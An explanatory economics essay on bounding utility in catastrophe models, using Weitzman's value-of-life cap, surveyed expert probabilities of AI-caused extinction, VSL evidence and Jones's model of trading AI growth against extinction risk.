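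He admits that the example rests on debatable assumptions, because φ may have an upper limit, v may not be below 1, and Harsanyi's argument for adding up utilities has critics. A real population is also finite, so its total must be finite. With 8 billion people drawn from the distribution above, the most fearful person would typically have a φ of about 23, and the average disutility at zero consumption would be in the trillions. The bound would again replace infinity with a huge number, this time one that depends on a handful of people.

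A more basic difficulty is that the example depends on how the government compares one person's utility with another's. Multiplying a person's utility function by a million doesn't change their choices among gambles, so we can't infer the right scale from those choices. Millner's formula gives the most fearful people by far the widest range of utility, which produces the infinity. If the government instead rescales everyone's utility to run from 0 to 1, the average also stays between 0 and 1, whatever happens to consumption.

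## What does a value-of-life cap imply at the probabilities discussed for AI?

We can infer how bad people think death is from their choices about the risk of dying, but not from their choices among ordinary gambles. Weitzman used choices about the risk of dying to set a bound in his model, and the dismal theorem describes what happens as that bound grows without limit. If the bound is fixed, the model gives finite answers, which take only a few lines of algebra to find for a single event such as extinction.

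### The cap inside Weitzman's model

Weitzman assumes that a person dies if consumption falls below a level D. He sets the utility of death at 0 and measures the utility of being alive from there:

U(C) = (C^(1−η) − D^(1−η)) / (1−η) when C is at least D, and 0 when C is lower

This is CRRA utility plus a constant. The constant doesn't change the slope, so the person makes the same choices as they would without it among gambles they are certain to survive. It matters only when death is one of the possible outcomes.

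The value-of-life cap, λ, is the rate at which this person trades consumption against the risk of death. Suppose they accept a small probability q of dying this year in return for extra consumption A. The deal leaves them exactly as well off as before if

(1 − q) × U(1 + A) = U(1)

When q is very small, the risk lowers the left-hand side by about q × U(1), and the extra consumption raises it by about A × U′(1). The slope U′(1) is 1 because today's consumption is 1, so the two effects cancel when A = q × U(1). Weitzman defines λ as A / q, so λ = U(1). If λ is 100, someone who consumes $20,000 a year wants $20 to accept a 1 in 100,000 chance of death.

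Setting U(1) equal to λ and solving for D gives

D = [1 + (η−1)λ]^(−1/(η−1))

With η at 2, D is 1/(1 + λ). Weitzman's very rough figure for the value of a statistical life was a hundred times yearly consumption (λ = 100), which makes D about 0.01, so falling to 1% of today's consumption is as bad as dying. With λ at 1,000, D is about 0.001. He concluded that climate economists should simulate losses of up to 99% of consumption, and perhaps more, before they cut off the tail.

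The formula requires η to be greater than 1. With η at 0.5, losing everything is equivalent to losing only two years' consumption, so no D gives a λ of 100. Above 1, D is very sensitive to η. A λ of 100 gives a D of 0.0004 if η is 1.5, and 0.15 if η is 4. The second value implies that living on 15% of today's average consumption is as bad as death, which is hard to believe because a great many people live on less. D is therefore a poor guide to the consumption level at which starvation begins, but it drops out when the catastrophe is extinction, as the next calculation shows.

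Weitzman defended this device only as better than the alternatives. In his setting, λ stands for something like the value of civilisation, or of all life on Earth. He thought the figure for an individual life might be much too small, and hoped at most to know λ to within about an order of magnitude. His starting point of 100 comes from individual choices, and whether such a number can be used to value the death of everyone is a separate question.

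### How much would a society pay to remove the risk?

Suppose extinction has probability p, and a society can remove this risk entirely by giving up a share w of its consumption. The most it would pay is the share that leaves it as well off as if it had paid nothing and taken the risk:

U(1 − w) = (1 − p) × U(1)

With η at 2, the left-hand side is 1 + λ − 1/(1−w) and the right-hand side is λ − pλ. Cancelling λ leaves 1/(1−w) = 1 + pλ, so

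w = pλ / (1 + pλ)

The product pλ is the expected loss from extinction, in units of today's consumption. When pλ is small, the society would give up almost that much consumption to avoid the risk. As pλ grows, each further unit given up hurts more, so the share w approaches 100% without reaching it.

Weitzman put willingness to pay at about 83% of consumption for a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends life, with λ at 1,000 and η at 2. The formula gives the same result, since pλ is 5 and 5/6 is about 83%.

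With λ at 100, the formula gives these results:

| Probability of extinction | Expected loss (years of consumption) | Share of one year's consumption | Share of each year's consumption, for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in a million | 0.0002 | 0.02% | 0.002% |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 9% | 1% |
| 1% | 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 5% | 5 | 83% | 33% |
| 10% | 10 | 91% | 50% |

The probability in the top row is of similar size to that of an asteroid strike. Weitzman used an asteroid of a size that hits the Earth once in a hundred million years, so the chance over two centuries is about 2 in a million. With the cap at 100, someone who consumes $20,000 a year would make a one-time payment of $4. This answers Nordhaus's objection about spending trillions on asteroids, but the same cap gives very large payments at the probabilities people discuss for AI.

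Estimates of the value of a statistical life compare it with consumption per year, so a λ of 100 means a hundred years of consumption, and the third column shows shares of a single year's consumption. Weitzman's 83% is also a share of one year's consumption, not a permanent sacrifice.

A society would normally spread such a payment. Giving up a share w in one year costs w/(1−w) in utility when η is 2. If ten such years together cost pλ, the yearly share is

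w = (pλ/10) / (1 + pλ/10)

This is the last column of the table, and it is approximate because it leaves out impatience, economic growth and the chance that extinction comes before the payments end. Spreading the payments over more years lowers the yearly share but raises the total. At a probability of 5%, people would give up 0.83 of a year's consumption if they had to pay within one year, and about 3.3 years' worth over ten. Weitzman's rough 2011 calculation, a 1 in 20 chance multiplied by 200 years of income, also has an expected loss of ten years. He read it as a willingness to pay ten years' income, but over ten years the formula gives half of each year's consumption, or five years in all, because it accounts for each further sacrifice hurting more than the last.

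Higher curvature has the opposite effect from the one it has in the dismal theorem. For any η above 1, the one-year share is

w = 1 − [1 + (η−1)pλ]^(−1/(η−1))

When pλ is 1, the payment is 50% of consumption with η at 2, 42% with η at 3 and 37% with η at 4. In the dismal theorem, a higher η makes deep poverty worse and so raises the value of protection. Here λ already fixes how bad extinction is, so a higher η only makes the payment more painful.

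The formula also assumes that money can remove the whole risk, which nobody can promise for AI. If spending lowers the probability from p to r, p in the formula becomes (p − r)/(1 − r). Lowering the risk from 10% to 9% is worth about 52% of one year's consumption, slightly more than removing a 1% risk. Lowering it from 1% to 0.9% is worth about 9%. The value depends far more on the size of the reduction than on the starting point. These shares are the most that society would pay, and the best budget may be much smaller if cheap measures remove most of the danger. Calculating that budget requires a full model of AI risk, including an assumption about how quickly the returns to spending fall.

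### The slope of utility and the level of death

How bad extinction is depends on the difference between the utility of living as people do today and the utility of not living at all. The finite slope at zero consumption that Pindyck and Millner proposed does not determine this difference, because an analyst can add any constant to the utility of being alive without changing the slope at any level of consumption.

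One way to fill the gap is to treat extinction as zero consumption. The result then depends on which bounded function the analyst picks, even among functions that agree about ordinary risks. For the three HARA functions compared earlier, the losses are:

| η and ν | Slope at zero (today = 1) | Loss from today's consumption to zero (years of consumption) | Share of one year's consumption to remove a 1% risk |
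|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0.25 | 16 | 4.7 | 4% |
| 2.1 and 0.024 | about 600 | 26 | 21% |
| 2.01 and 0.0025 | about 43,000 | 210 | 68% |

The function in the top row can't easily be combined with a λ of 100. If zero consumption is only 4.7 units worse than life today and death is 100 units worse, a person would much rather live with nothing than die. That makes little sense if, as Pindyck observed, having nothing to consume usually means death. Either the slope must rise much higher than 16, or utility must drop suddenly at some survival level, like the jump in marginal utility that Pindyck allowed for. Millner recognises that anyone using a HARA function must still justify their choice of ν and decide how to value human extinction.

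In Weitzman's model, life today is λ units better than death, and with η at 2 the slope of utility at D is (1 + λ)², which is about 10,000 for a λ of 100 and about a million for a λ of 1,000. In Pindyck's example with a fat-tailed temperature distribution, the price of a sure unit was 63 at the first cap and 298 at the second. A tenfold increase in λ raises that price by a factor of less than five in his example, but raises the expected loss from extinction by a factor of ten. So an error in λ matters more for extinction than for Pindyck's climate damages.

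### A single lump of probability

Extinction is one outcome with one probability, but if an analyst represents it as zero consumption, then by Millner's result CRRA utility with η of 1 or more still makes the loss infinite. The analyst gets the same answer whether the chance of extinction is one in a trillion or one in ten, so evidence about the probability makes no difference.

Assigning a finite loss to extinction removes this infinity. If extinction is λ units worse than life today, the expected loss is pλ, so evidence about p matters again. The analyst doesn't need to know the shape of a tail or how many observations went into estimating it. But for a fat-tailed climate risk, even after setting λ, the analyst must still estimate how likely consumption is to fall by 90%, 99% or 99.9%.

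Uncertainty also has a simpler effect here than in the dismal theorem. The expected loss from extinction is proportional to p, so an analyst who is unsure about p can use the average of the possible values, and the uncertainty raises willingness to pay only if it raises that average. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that AI poses no extinction risk and a 10% chance that the risk is 10% should act as if the risk were 1%. With λ at 100, that means paying up to half of one year's consumption to remove it.

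The same holds for λ. If we take Weitzman's order of magnitude literally, λ might be anything from 10 to 1,000, and at a probability of 1% the share of one year's consumption ranges from 9% to 91%. An analyst who gives equal weight to 10, 100 and 1,000 gets an average λ of 370 and a share of 79%. The highest value accounts for most of that average, much as the worst outcomes account for most of the expected loss in a fat tail. Weitzman's complaint that the answer depends on a poorly understood number therefore still applies, but the number is now explicit and people can argue about it.

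### What probabilities do experts give?

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its latest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. It covers people who had published at leading AI venues. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the group collected the answers in December 2024. It invited 19,874 people, about 10% of them replied, and 1,580 remained after the group removed those it had invited by mistake.

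The researchers estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, which drew 1,489 answers, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. In a published account of the 2023 round, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction.

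An analyst who trusts all respondents equally should use the mean, because the expected loss is proportional to p. With λ at 100, the mean of 18% gives 64% of each year's consumption for ten years, compared with 50% for the median. But the question combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, and λ applies only to death. The combined figure doesn't show how much of the probability is extinction. If extinction accounts for a tenth of the median respondent's 10%, the relevant probability is 1% and the yearly share over ten years falls to 9%.

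Some estimates concern extinction alone. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports a figure of about 3% for the chance that AI wipes out humanity before the century ends, which comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute organised. With λ at 100, that gives 23% of consumption a year for ten years.

Some current and former AI company employees have recently given higher numbers. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that this was not Anthropic's estimate and that he considers the risk from current models low. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two other estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about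 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if governments don't regulate and companies don't agree to slow down.

These are a few individuals who chose to speak. Irving was among twelve current and former laboratory staff whom the non-profit Palisade Research interviewed. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the interviews, says that Palisade found its subjects through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety teams are over-represented. AI Impacts' sample probably under-represents staff of the leading companies, according to its researchers, because those staff now publish less at academic venues.

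Other expert probabilities should not be used in the formula. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm over five years from 18 of 24 types of AI risk. But harm counted as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, so multiplying these probabilities by the value of everyone's life would greatly overstate the expected loss.

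### Do these estimates carry any information?

Several critics think the probabilities quoted for AI catastrophe carry very little weight. In *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), the data journalist Amanda Shendruk argues that the figures people quote have no data to support them and distract from what is really going on. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be open to proof or disproof. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how the AI Impacts survey frames its question. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its methods.

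The survey contains good evidence that wording matters. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could automate every occupation, the answer was 2098, and its researchers can't fully explain the 56-year gap. They also warn that even experts may misjudge an unprecedented risk.

Some answers seem hard to reconcile with a 10% chance of catastrophe. In the same survey, 34% said they would be most optimistic if AI development went faster than now, and the same share preferred a slower pace. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Someone with a λ of 100 who believed the risk of extinction was 10% would give up half their consumption for a decade to remove it. Perhaps these researchers expect great benefits from AI,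 or doubt that anyone can reduce the risk. They may also have given the questionnaire rough estimates that they would never bet on.

Asking more sources doesn't help if they all draw on the same opinions. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the survey question to 241 AI models from 33 developers. Kauk warns that their answers probably reflect published expert polls and developers' training choices.

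Weak evidence for a small probability is no reason to set it to exactly 0, as Weitzman argued about climate change. An analyst who rejects every survey still needs some value of p, and a value below 1 in 10,000 also needs an argument. The record of past impacts provides that argument for asteroids, but there is no comparable record for AI.

We can rely less on the surveys by running the formula backwards to find how large a reduction in risk would justify a given payment. With λ at 100, giving up 1% of consumption a year for ten years is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of extinction by at least about 0.1 percentage points. With λ at 1,000, 0.01 points is enough. Opponents of such a programme don't need to show that the experts' 10% is wrong, since they could argue that the money would achieve less than this or that λ is far below 100. Supporters can also doubt the 10%, but they must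 explain how the spending would lower the risk by 0.1 points.

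## Can the value of a statistical life be used to price the death of everyone?

Weitzman's starting value for λ, a hundred years of consumption, comes from how people treat small risks to their own lives. Extinction is a much larger risk that everyone would face together, and it would leave no survivors. Whether λ can be applied to extinction depends on what the original figure measures.

### Where the figure comes from

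Suppose 100,000 people each pay $100 for something that lowers their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them dies. Economists then put the value of a statistical life (VSL) in this group at $10 million, although nobody in the group has agreed to die for that sum and hardly anyone would.

Most American estimates come from wages. Economists compare workers with similar education and experience whose jobs have different fatality rates. If jobs with an extra 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death pay $1,000 more a year, the VSL is $10 million. The method assumes that workers know the risks, and it reflects the preferences of people who chose dangerous jobs, who may mind danger less than others do. Surveys instead ask people what they would pay for a safer road or a better treatment. They can cover anyone, but people often name almost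 the same sum for a small reduction in risk as for one ten times larger, so the VSL depends on which reduction the researcher asks about.

Governments use these estimates to decide which safety rules are worth their cost. The US Department of Transportation used $13.7 million for 2024. The Environmental Protection Agency has long used $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, adjusted for inflation and income. British departments use roughly £2 million, a figure that goes back to surveys in the 1990s. Average consumption is about $58,000 a year in the United States and £24,000 in Britain, so the American transport figure equals about 240 years of consumption and the British one about 80.

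Weitzman took 100 as roughly consistent with two reviews of the evidence, from 2003 and 2007, and found the range of estimates disturbingly wide even for an individual life. The choice of ratio matters because, at a 1% risk of extinction, people would give up 7% of their consumption each year for ten years with the British ratio and 19% with the American one.

He also pointed out that λ is related to an older concept in game theory. In 1977 Robert Aumann and Mordecai Kurz defined a person's "fear of ruin", which measures how reluctant they are to take a gamble with a small chance of losing everything they have. It equals the person's utility divided by the slope of their utility function. In 2005 Jérôme Foncel and Nicolas Treich showed that this is essentially the same as the VSL. So the VSL contains a measure of how much better living is than dying, which can still be useful where the dollar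 figure is not.

### Why the price doesn't scale

Multiplying the $13.7 million value of a statistical life by the population of the United States gives about $4.7 quadrillion, about 160 times the country's yearly output. Americans couldn't pay this even to avoid certain extinction. The multiplication fails because each additional dollar a person gives up is a greater loss to them than the last.

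The opposite happens when someone has to be paid to accept a risk. Each extra dollar then brings less benefit, and the compensation grows faster than the risk. With λ at 100 and η at 2, Weitzman's utility function gives these amounts, as shares of one year's consumption:

| Risk of death | Small-risk price, multiplied up | Most a person would pay to remove it | Least a person would accept to bear it |
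|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 9% | 11% |
| 0.5% | 50% | 33% | 101% |
| 0.9% | 90% | 47% | 990% |
| 1% | 100% | 50% | no amount is enough |

The last entry follows from the ceiling on utility. When η is 2, unlimited consumption for one year adds only 1 unit of utility, which equals the expected loss from a 1% risk of losing 100 units. If the person could spend the money over forty years, the most they could gain would be 40 units, and the largest risk they would take for any amount of money would be about 29%.

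At the probabilities people discuss for AI, it matters whether we ask what people would pay to remove a risk or what they would accept to bear it. The first question seems right for an asteroid, which no one caused, but the second seems better when a company wants to do something that might kill people who never agreed to it. A λ of 100 justifies spending up to half a year's consumption to remove a 1% risk, but it also implies that no sum paid within a year could compensate someone for bearing that risk.

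Multiplying expected deaths by the value of a statistical life still works when everyone shares a risk that is tiny for each person. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, calculated expected deaths for a collider at Brookhaven in New York State, which some people feared might produce a kind of matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists generally found the theoretical case against this convincing. One group also used astronomical evidence to put the probability below 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year run, and called this bound safe. Kent multiplied it by the world's population and got an upper limit of 120 expected deaths, which he did not find reassuring, though he stressed that the true risk might be far smaller. At the American transport figure, 120 deaths come to about $1.6 billion.

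### Dying alone and dying together

People who think about their own deaths usually assume that others will live on. Being able to leave money to their children makes death somewhat less bad, and the VSL already reflects this. If the thought of providing for heirs is worth 20 years of consumption to someone whose λ is 100, then dying with no heirs left alive would be as bad for them as losing 120 years of consumption.

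The death of everyone they love seems to matter more. If a parent counts the lives of their partner and two children as each half as important as their own, their total loss from extinction would be 250 instead of 100. But concern for others raises λ only if people care more about their relatives' survival than about their relatives' comfort, as many parents probably do. If the parent cares about the family's welfare in general, they also care about the consumption the family gives up to pay for protection. Their concern then multiplies both the cost and the benefit by 2.5, so the amount worth paying doesn't change.

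Grief, by contrast, is a reason to use a lower VSL for extinction. People pay for their own safety partly to spare their families the loss. Extinction would leave nobody bereaved, so that part of the VSL would not apply.

Economists have done more work on disasters that kill only some people. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2021), Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck noted that most models of catastrophe had counted only lost consumption. They used the VSL to convert deaths into the fall in consumption that people would find equally bad. They found that people would pay 10% or more of annual consumption to avoid major pandemics, partly because a pandemic can also shrink the economy. The threat of pandemics also raised the amount people would pay to avoid purely economic disasters.

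A disaster that destroys consumption leaves the survivors poor, so each additional unit of consumption is worth more to them. A disaster that only kills may leave the survivors about as rich as before. The value of a statistical life (VSL) puts deaths and lost consumption on one scale, so one can be converted into the other.

A rough version of the conversion gives a plausible result for a small risk of death but not for certain death. It assumes people have forty years left to live and ignores growth and impatience. With λ at 100 and η at 2, a 1% chance of death is as bad as a permanent 2.4% fall in consumption, while certain death is as bad as a permanent 71% fall. For the average American, a 71% fall would mean living on about $17,000 a year. With λ at 240, the fall is 86%, which leaves about $8,000. Billions of people live on less than this and plainly don't regard it as equivalent to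 death.

So λ and η can't both be right. Either λ is above 1,000, or marginal utility rises more slowly as people get poorer than Weitzman's function assumes. The second explanation fits the VSL evidence better, because with η at 1 and λ at 240, life stops being worth living only below about 0.25% of American consumption. But then his formula for payment changes too. People would make larger sacrifices for the same λ, because large sacrifices would be easier to bear.

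### Do people think mass deaths are worse?

Some people may consider a thousand deaths in one disaster worse than a thousand deaths in separate accidents. Economists call this preference catastrophe aversion, and it would justify a higher VSL for shared risks. Some regulators act on it. Dutch guidelines for sites that handle dangerous chemicals allow an accident that kills 10 or more people at most once in 100,000 years, and one that kills 100 or more at most once in 10 million years, so the permitted frequency falls a hundredfold when the number of deaths rises tenfold.

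The public may not share this preference. Christoph Rheinberger and Nicolas Treich, in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (2017), reviewed studies of how people choose between one large accident and many small ones with the same total number of deaths. They found mixed evidence, with more against catastrophe aversion than for it.

They also explain why catastrophe aversion may conflict with fairness. Imagine two people in danger. Under the first policy, a coin toss decides whether both live or both die. Under the second, exactly one dies, chosen at random. Under either policy, each person has a 50% risk of death and the expected number of deaths is one. Someone averse to catastrophe prefers the second policy because it rules out two deaths. Someone who cares about equality may prefer the first because both people share the same fate.

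These studies concern accidents that most people survive, so they may miss what is special about extinction. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the second and third was much greater than the difference between the first and second, because the survivors of the second war could rebuild.

Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States versions of this question for *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). Most respondents disagreed with Parfit. They thought extinction was very bad and that people should prevent it, but only about a quarter found it uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. That share rose to about half when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to about three quarters when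 they described a very good future that extinction would prevent.

The first answer supports using the ordinary VSL. If people judge a catastrophe mainly by how many die, extinction is about as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive, and each person's valuation of their own life is a sensible starting point. But the later answers show that this judgment is unstable, because a few sentences about the future changed what most people thought.

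### What spending on asteroids reveals

People's behaviour may be more reliable than what they tell researchers. Nordhaus imagined an asteroid that humanity could deflect for $10 trillion. A society with CRRA utility and η above 1 would pay this even if the probability of impact were 10^(−20), or 10^(−1,000,000). He thought real societies accept a tiny chance of total loss when preventing it is ruinously expensive, and compared this to the finite value that health economists give to avoiding a death. Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe* popularised the argument and pointed out that people do not spend such sums to avoid remote risks.

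Actual spending was small. The American Prospect's *Deep Impact* put NASA's budget for tracking dangerous asteroids at a little over $4 million a year, and Open Philanthropy's *Asteroid Detection* later put it at about $20 million. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of the asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020. The US National Research Council estimated that reaching the goal even ten years late would take $50 million a year. According to a report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Asteroid Deflection as a Public Good* (2009), the administration had not asked for new money and Congress had not provided any. NASA has spent more since. Its DART spacecraft, which cost about $325 million, deliberately struck a small asteroid in 2022 and changed its orbit.

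These sums are good evidence against an infinite loss, but very weak evidence on whether λ should be 100. Weitzman's asteroid has a yearly probability of about 1 in 100 million. With λ at 100, Americans would pay a millionth of their yearly consumption to remove that risk. Around 2010 this was about $10 million, which lies between the two budget figures. With λ at 1,000 it would have been $100 million. The comparison can't be precise, because tracking doesn't remove the whole risk and the same programme also guards against smaller and much more frequent impacts. To show that governments treat extinction as a modest loss, someone would need a risk on which governments spend clearly less than λ implies.

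Low spending can also have causes unrelated to the value of preventing a catastrophe. A country that deflects an asteroid protects the whole world but pays the whole cost, so each government has a reason to wait for another to act. An essay from the Hoover Institution argues that the US government is almost certainly spending too little for this reason. Nordhaus also recognised, in discussing policy, that if no available measure can stop the worst impacts, even an enormous loss gives no reason to spend money trying to prevent them.

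Weitzman objected instead to Nordhaus's warning that anyone who accepted the dismal theorem would "dissolve in a sea of anxiety" over countless possible disasters. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), he called this guilt by association, since neglecting the risk of an asteroid would not make climate change any safer. He is right, but his reply doesn't address the inference from spending to utility, which is the stronger part of Nordhaus's case.

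Millner disputes the inference itself. His warning about small samples applies to asteroid budgets, because the few people who set them are unlikely to include the most risk-averse members of society.

How strong this reply is depends on whether the government adds up utility or money, because nobody can pay more than they have. Suppose that 1 American in 22,000, about the share of very fearful people in Millner's example, would give up everything they consume to remove a remote risk. Together they would contribute about $900 million a year. That is far more than the asteroid budgets above, so Millner is right that a small sample can badly underestimate what a whole society would pay. But it is less than 0.005% of American consumption. A fearful minority can therefore make the social loss nearly infinite if the government adds up utilities on Millner's scale, but not if it adds up what people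 are willing to pay.

The Brookhaven case shows how much the acceptable risk depends on who sets it. In the first version of their safety review, one group of physicists described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They removed this language after Kent criticised it. Kent compared the danger with official policy on radiation and concluded that consistency would require a risk of no more than about 1 in 10^15 a year, even without counting future generations. The two standards differ by a factor of about ten billion. Kent objected that such decisions rested on the personal criteria of whichever scientists the laboratories chose to consult.

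### One deadly pill in a billion

A thought experiment gives more direct evidence about people who refuse tiny risks. In 1998 the economist Olivier Chanel asked people to imagine being offered $220,000 to swallow a pill chosen at random from a billion identical pills, one of which was deadly. About half refused. He repeated the experiment in 2009, and he and Graciela Chichilnisky published an analysis in 2013.

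Under the standard VSL calculation, almost everyone should accept $220,000 to take a one-in-a-billion risk of death. *Risk aversion and Catastrophic risks* (Blasco and Chichilnisky, 2018) gives $1.7 million to $7 million as the generally accepted range for the VSL. At the top of that range, the risk is worth $0.007, and the offer is about 30 million times as much. Taken literally, refusing it means valuing one's life at more than $220 trillion, well above the world's yearly output.

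Blasco and Chichilnisky first tried to explain the refusals by risk aversion. They treated life as a form of wealth and looked for utility functions under which someone whose life was worth between $1.7 million and $7 million would be indifferent to the offer. They rejected −x^(−γ), with γ between 5.3 and 10, because at γ = 7 a coin toss between $100 and $200 would be worth only $110. The other candidate was −e^(−γx), with γ between about 0.000003 and 0.000014. They found it reasonable because the same coin toss would be worth almost exactly $150.

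The second function passes that test only because the stakes are small. The paper's equation also gives the price a person with this function would ask for taking larger risks. For a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, that price is between about $900,000 and $3 million, depending on γ, while workers accept a risk of that size for about $100. The function explains the pill refusals but also predicts that people would refuse ordinary jobs, so risk aversion of this kind can't reconcile the experiment with the wage evidence.

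Some subjects would not take a potentially fatal pill for money, however small the chance of death. Assuming that death has finite utility, Blasco and Chichilnisky show that expected utility can't account for this, because as the probability of death shrinks towards zero, the expected utility of the deal approaches that of receiving the money. The refusals would be consistent with expected utility if utility had no lower bound and death were infinitely bad, as zero consumption is under CRRA utility with η of 1 or more.

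Few of the people who refused $220,000 to take a pill with a one in a billion risk of death can avoid such risks in daily life. At American accident rates, a driver runs that risk in a little over 100 metres. The people who refused may have distrusted the odds, disliked the idea of selling a chance of their own death, or given an answer that they would reconsider if the money were real. The offer was hypothetical, and Blasco and Chichilnisky don't report how many people took part.

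Chichilnisky's own solution adds a second term to expected utility. The ordinary expectation gets weight θ, and the worst case gets weight 1 − θ, however unlikely it is. With life worth $3 million and a payment of $220,000, anyone whose θ is below about 0.93 refuses no matter how small the risk of death, and different values of θ can describe all the answers in the experiment. But someone with θ at 0.9 would demand at least $300,000 to accept any risk of death, including the risk of driving to work.

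This rule would also be a poor guide to spending on preventing extinction, because the extra penalty stays the same until the probability reaches exactly zero. Lowering the risk from 10% to 1% would be valued slightly less than under ordinary expected utility, since θ is below 1. Only eliminating the risk would remove the large extra penalty, and nobody can offer that for AI.

### The value of a civilisation

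Weitzman never claimed that the VSL was the right number for his purpose, and he presumed that the value of "statistical civilization as we know it" would be much higher than 100. He justified the method by arguing that a society that spends money to lower the probability of its own end faces the same kind of choice as a person who spends money to lower the probability of their own death. He used 1,000 as an example, without evidence for that particular figure.

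The analogy was especially loose for climate change. The second of the two periods in his model is about two centuries away, so nobody alive today would die in the catastrophe he was valuing. The ordinary VSL measures people's concern for their own survival, so it would strictly be zero here, and λ represented only concern for something other than one's own life.

Many people who expect an AI catastrophe, by contrast, expect it within decades, and it would kill people who are now alive and already spend money to stay alive. The VSL therefore applies to a large part of the loss, and some evidence supports a λ of 100 or 240 for that part. The rest is the value people place on human culture, unfinished projects and other species, as well as the lives of people not yet born. A survey could try to measure some of it by asking what people would pay to prevent an extinction that would happen long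 after their own deaths.

Multiplying the value of a statistical life (VSL) by a large probability of death overstates what people would pay to avoid the risk and understates what they would accept to bear it. As a measure of lost welfare, the VSL is closer to a floor, because everyone's death would also mean the loss of people's heirs and of civilisation. No one would be left to grieve, which lowers the loss, but probably by less. The floor isn't guaranteed, because official VSLs already differ by a factor of three, and someone who expects humanity's future to be miserable might count its end as a partial gain.

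It is much harder to say how far above the floor the right number is, and we can't tell from the evidence on wages, asteroids or pills whether to use 100 or 1,000.

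## What do economic models of AI risk find when utility is bounded?

The value-of-life cap measures how bad extinction would be. To decide whether to develop a dangerous technology, or how much to spend on its safety, a society also needs to know the technology's benefits and how well the spending works. Several economists have built models of AI that include either the benefits or the effectiveness of safety spending. Most of these models use the same kind of utility function as Weitzman, CRRA utility plus a constant that makes living better than dying.

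The infinity in the dismal theorem comes from consumption near zero. In these models AI either makes people richer or kills them, so nobody's consumption gets near zero. Utility at high consumption matters instead. If η is above 1, utility has a ceiling, however much consumption grows.

### Trading a risk of extinction for growth

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year, about five times the usual American rate, but has a constant yearly chance h of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to run it. To keep things simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. After choosing T years, people either die or consume e^(0.1T) times today's amount for ever. Utility in each year is

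u(c) = ū + c^(1−η)/(1−η)

with log c as the second term when η is 1. Death has a utility of 0. When η is above 1, the second term is negative and shrinks towards zero as people get richer, so ū is the ceiling.

Jones derives ū, the ceiling on utility, from the VSL. A VSL of $10 million for someone with 40 years left to live comes to $250,000 per year of life. A year of life today is therefore worth about 6 years of average American consumption, which is $40,000 a year. With η at 2, this puts ū at 7.

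Running the AI for one more year raises consumption by 10% for good and costs a probability h of losing everything. It pays to continue as long as the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is below 0.10/h. That value rises with wealth, because richer people get less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying. With h at 1%, society should stop when a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption:

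| η | Consumption at the stopping point (today = 1) | Years of AI growth | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

With log utility, the value of a year of life rises by 1 each time consumption grows 2.7-fold, so going from 6 to 10 takes about 55-fold growth. With η = 2, the value is 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's, so it reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher.

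If h is 2% instead of 1%, the cutoff is 5, which is below 6, so society should not use the AI at all, for any curvature in the table. In this model, whether society should start using the AI depends on the VSL, while the curvature affects how far it should go. The break-even yearly risk is about 1.7% with Jones's figure. It would be 5% with the British VSL, which is worth about 80 years of consumption, and 0.4% with a λ of 1,000. Jones says he made up his two values of h.

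He also points out that poorer people should be more willing to gamble. With η at 2, a year of life for someone who consumes half as much as the average American is worth 2.5 years of their consumption, and they would accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 4% in return for 10% growth. But for someone who consumes $8,000 a year, a fifth of the average, the acceptable risk is 25% a year, which is absurd. Below about $5,700 a year, the function gives life negative utility, so like Weitzman's it treats many actual lives as worse than death. Its results are therefore only credible for people about as rich as the average American.

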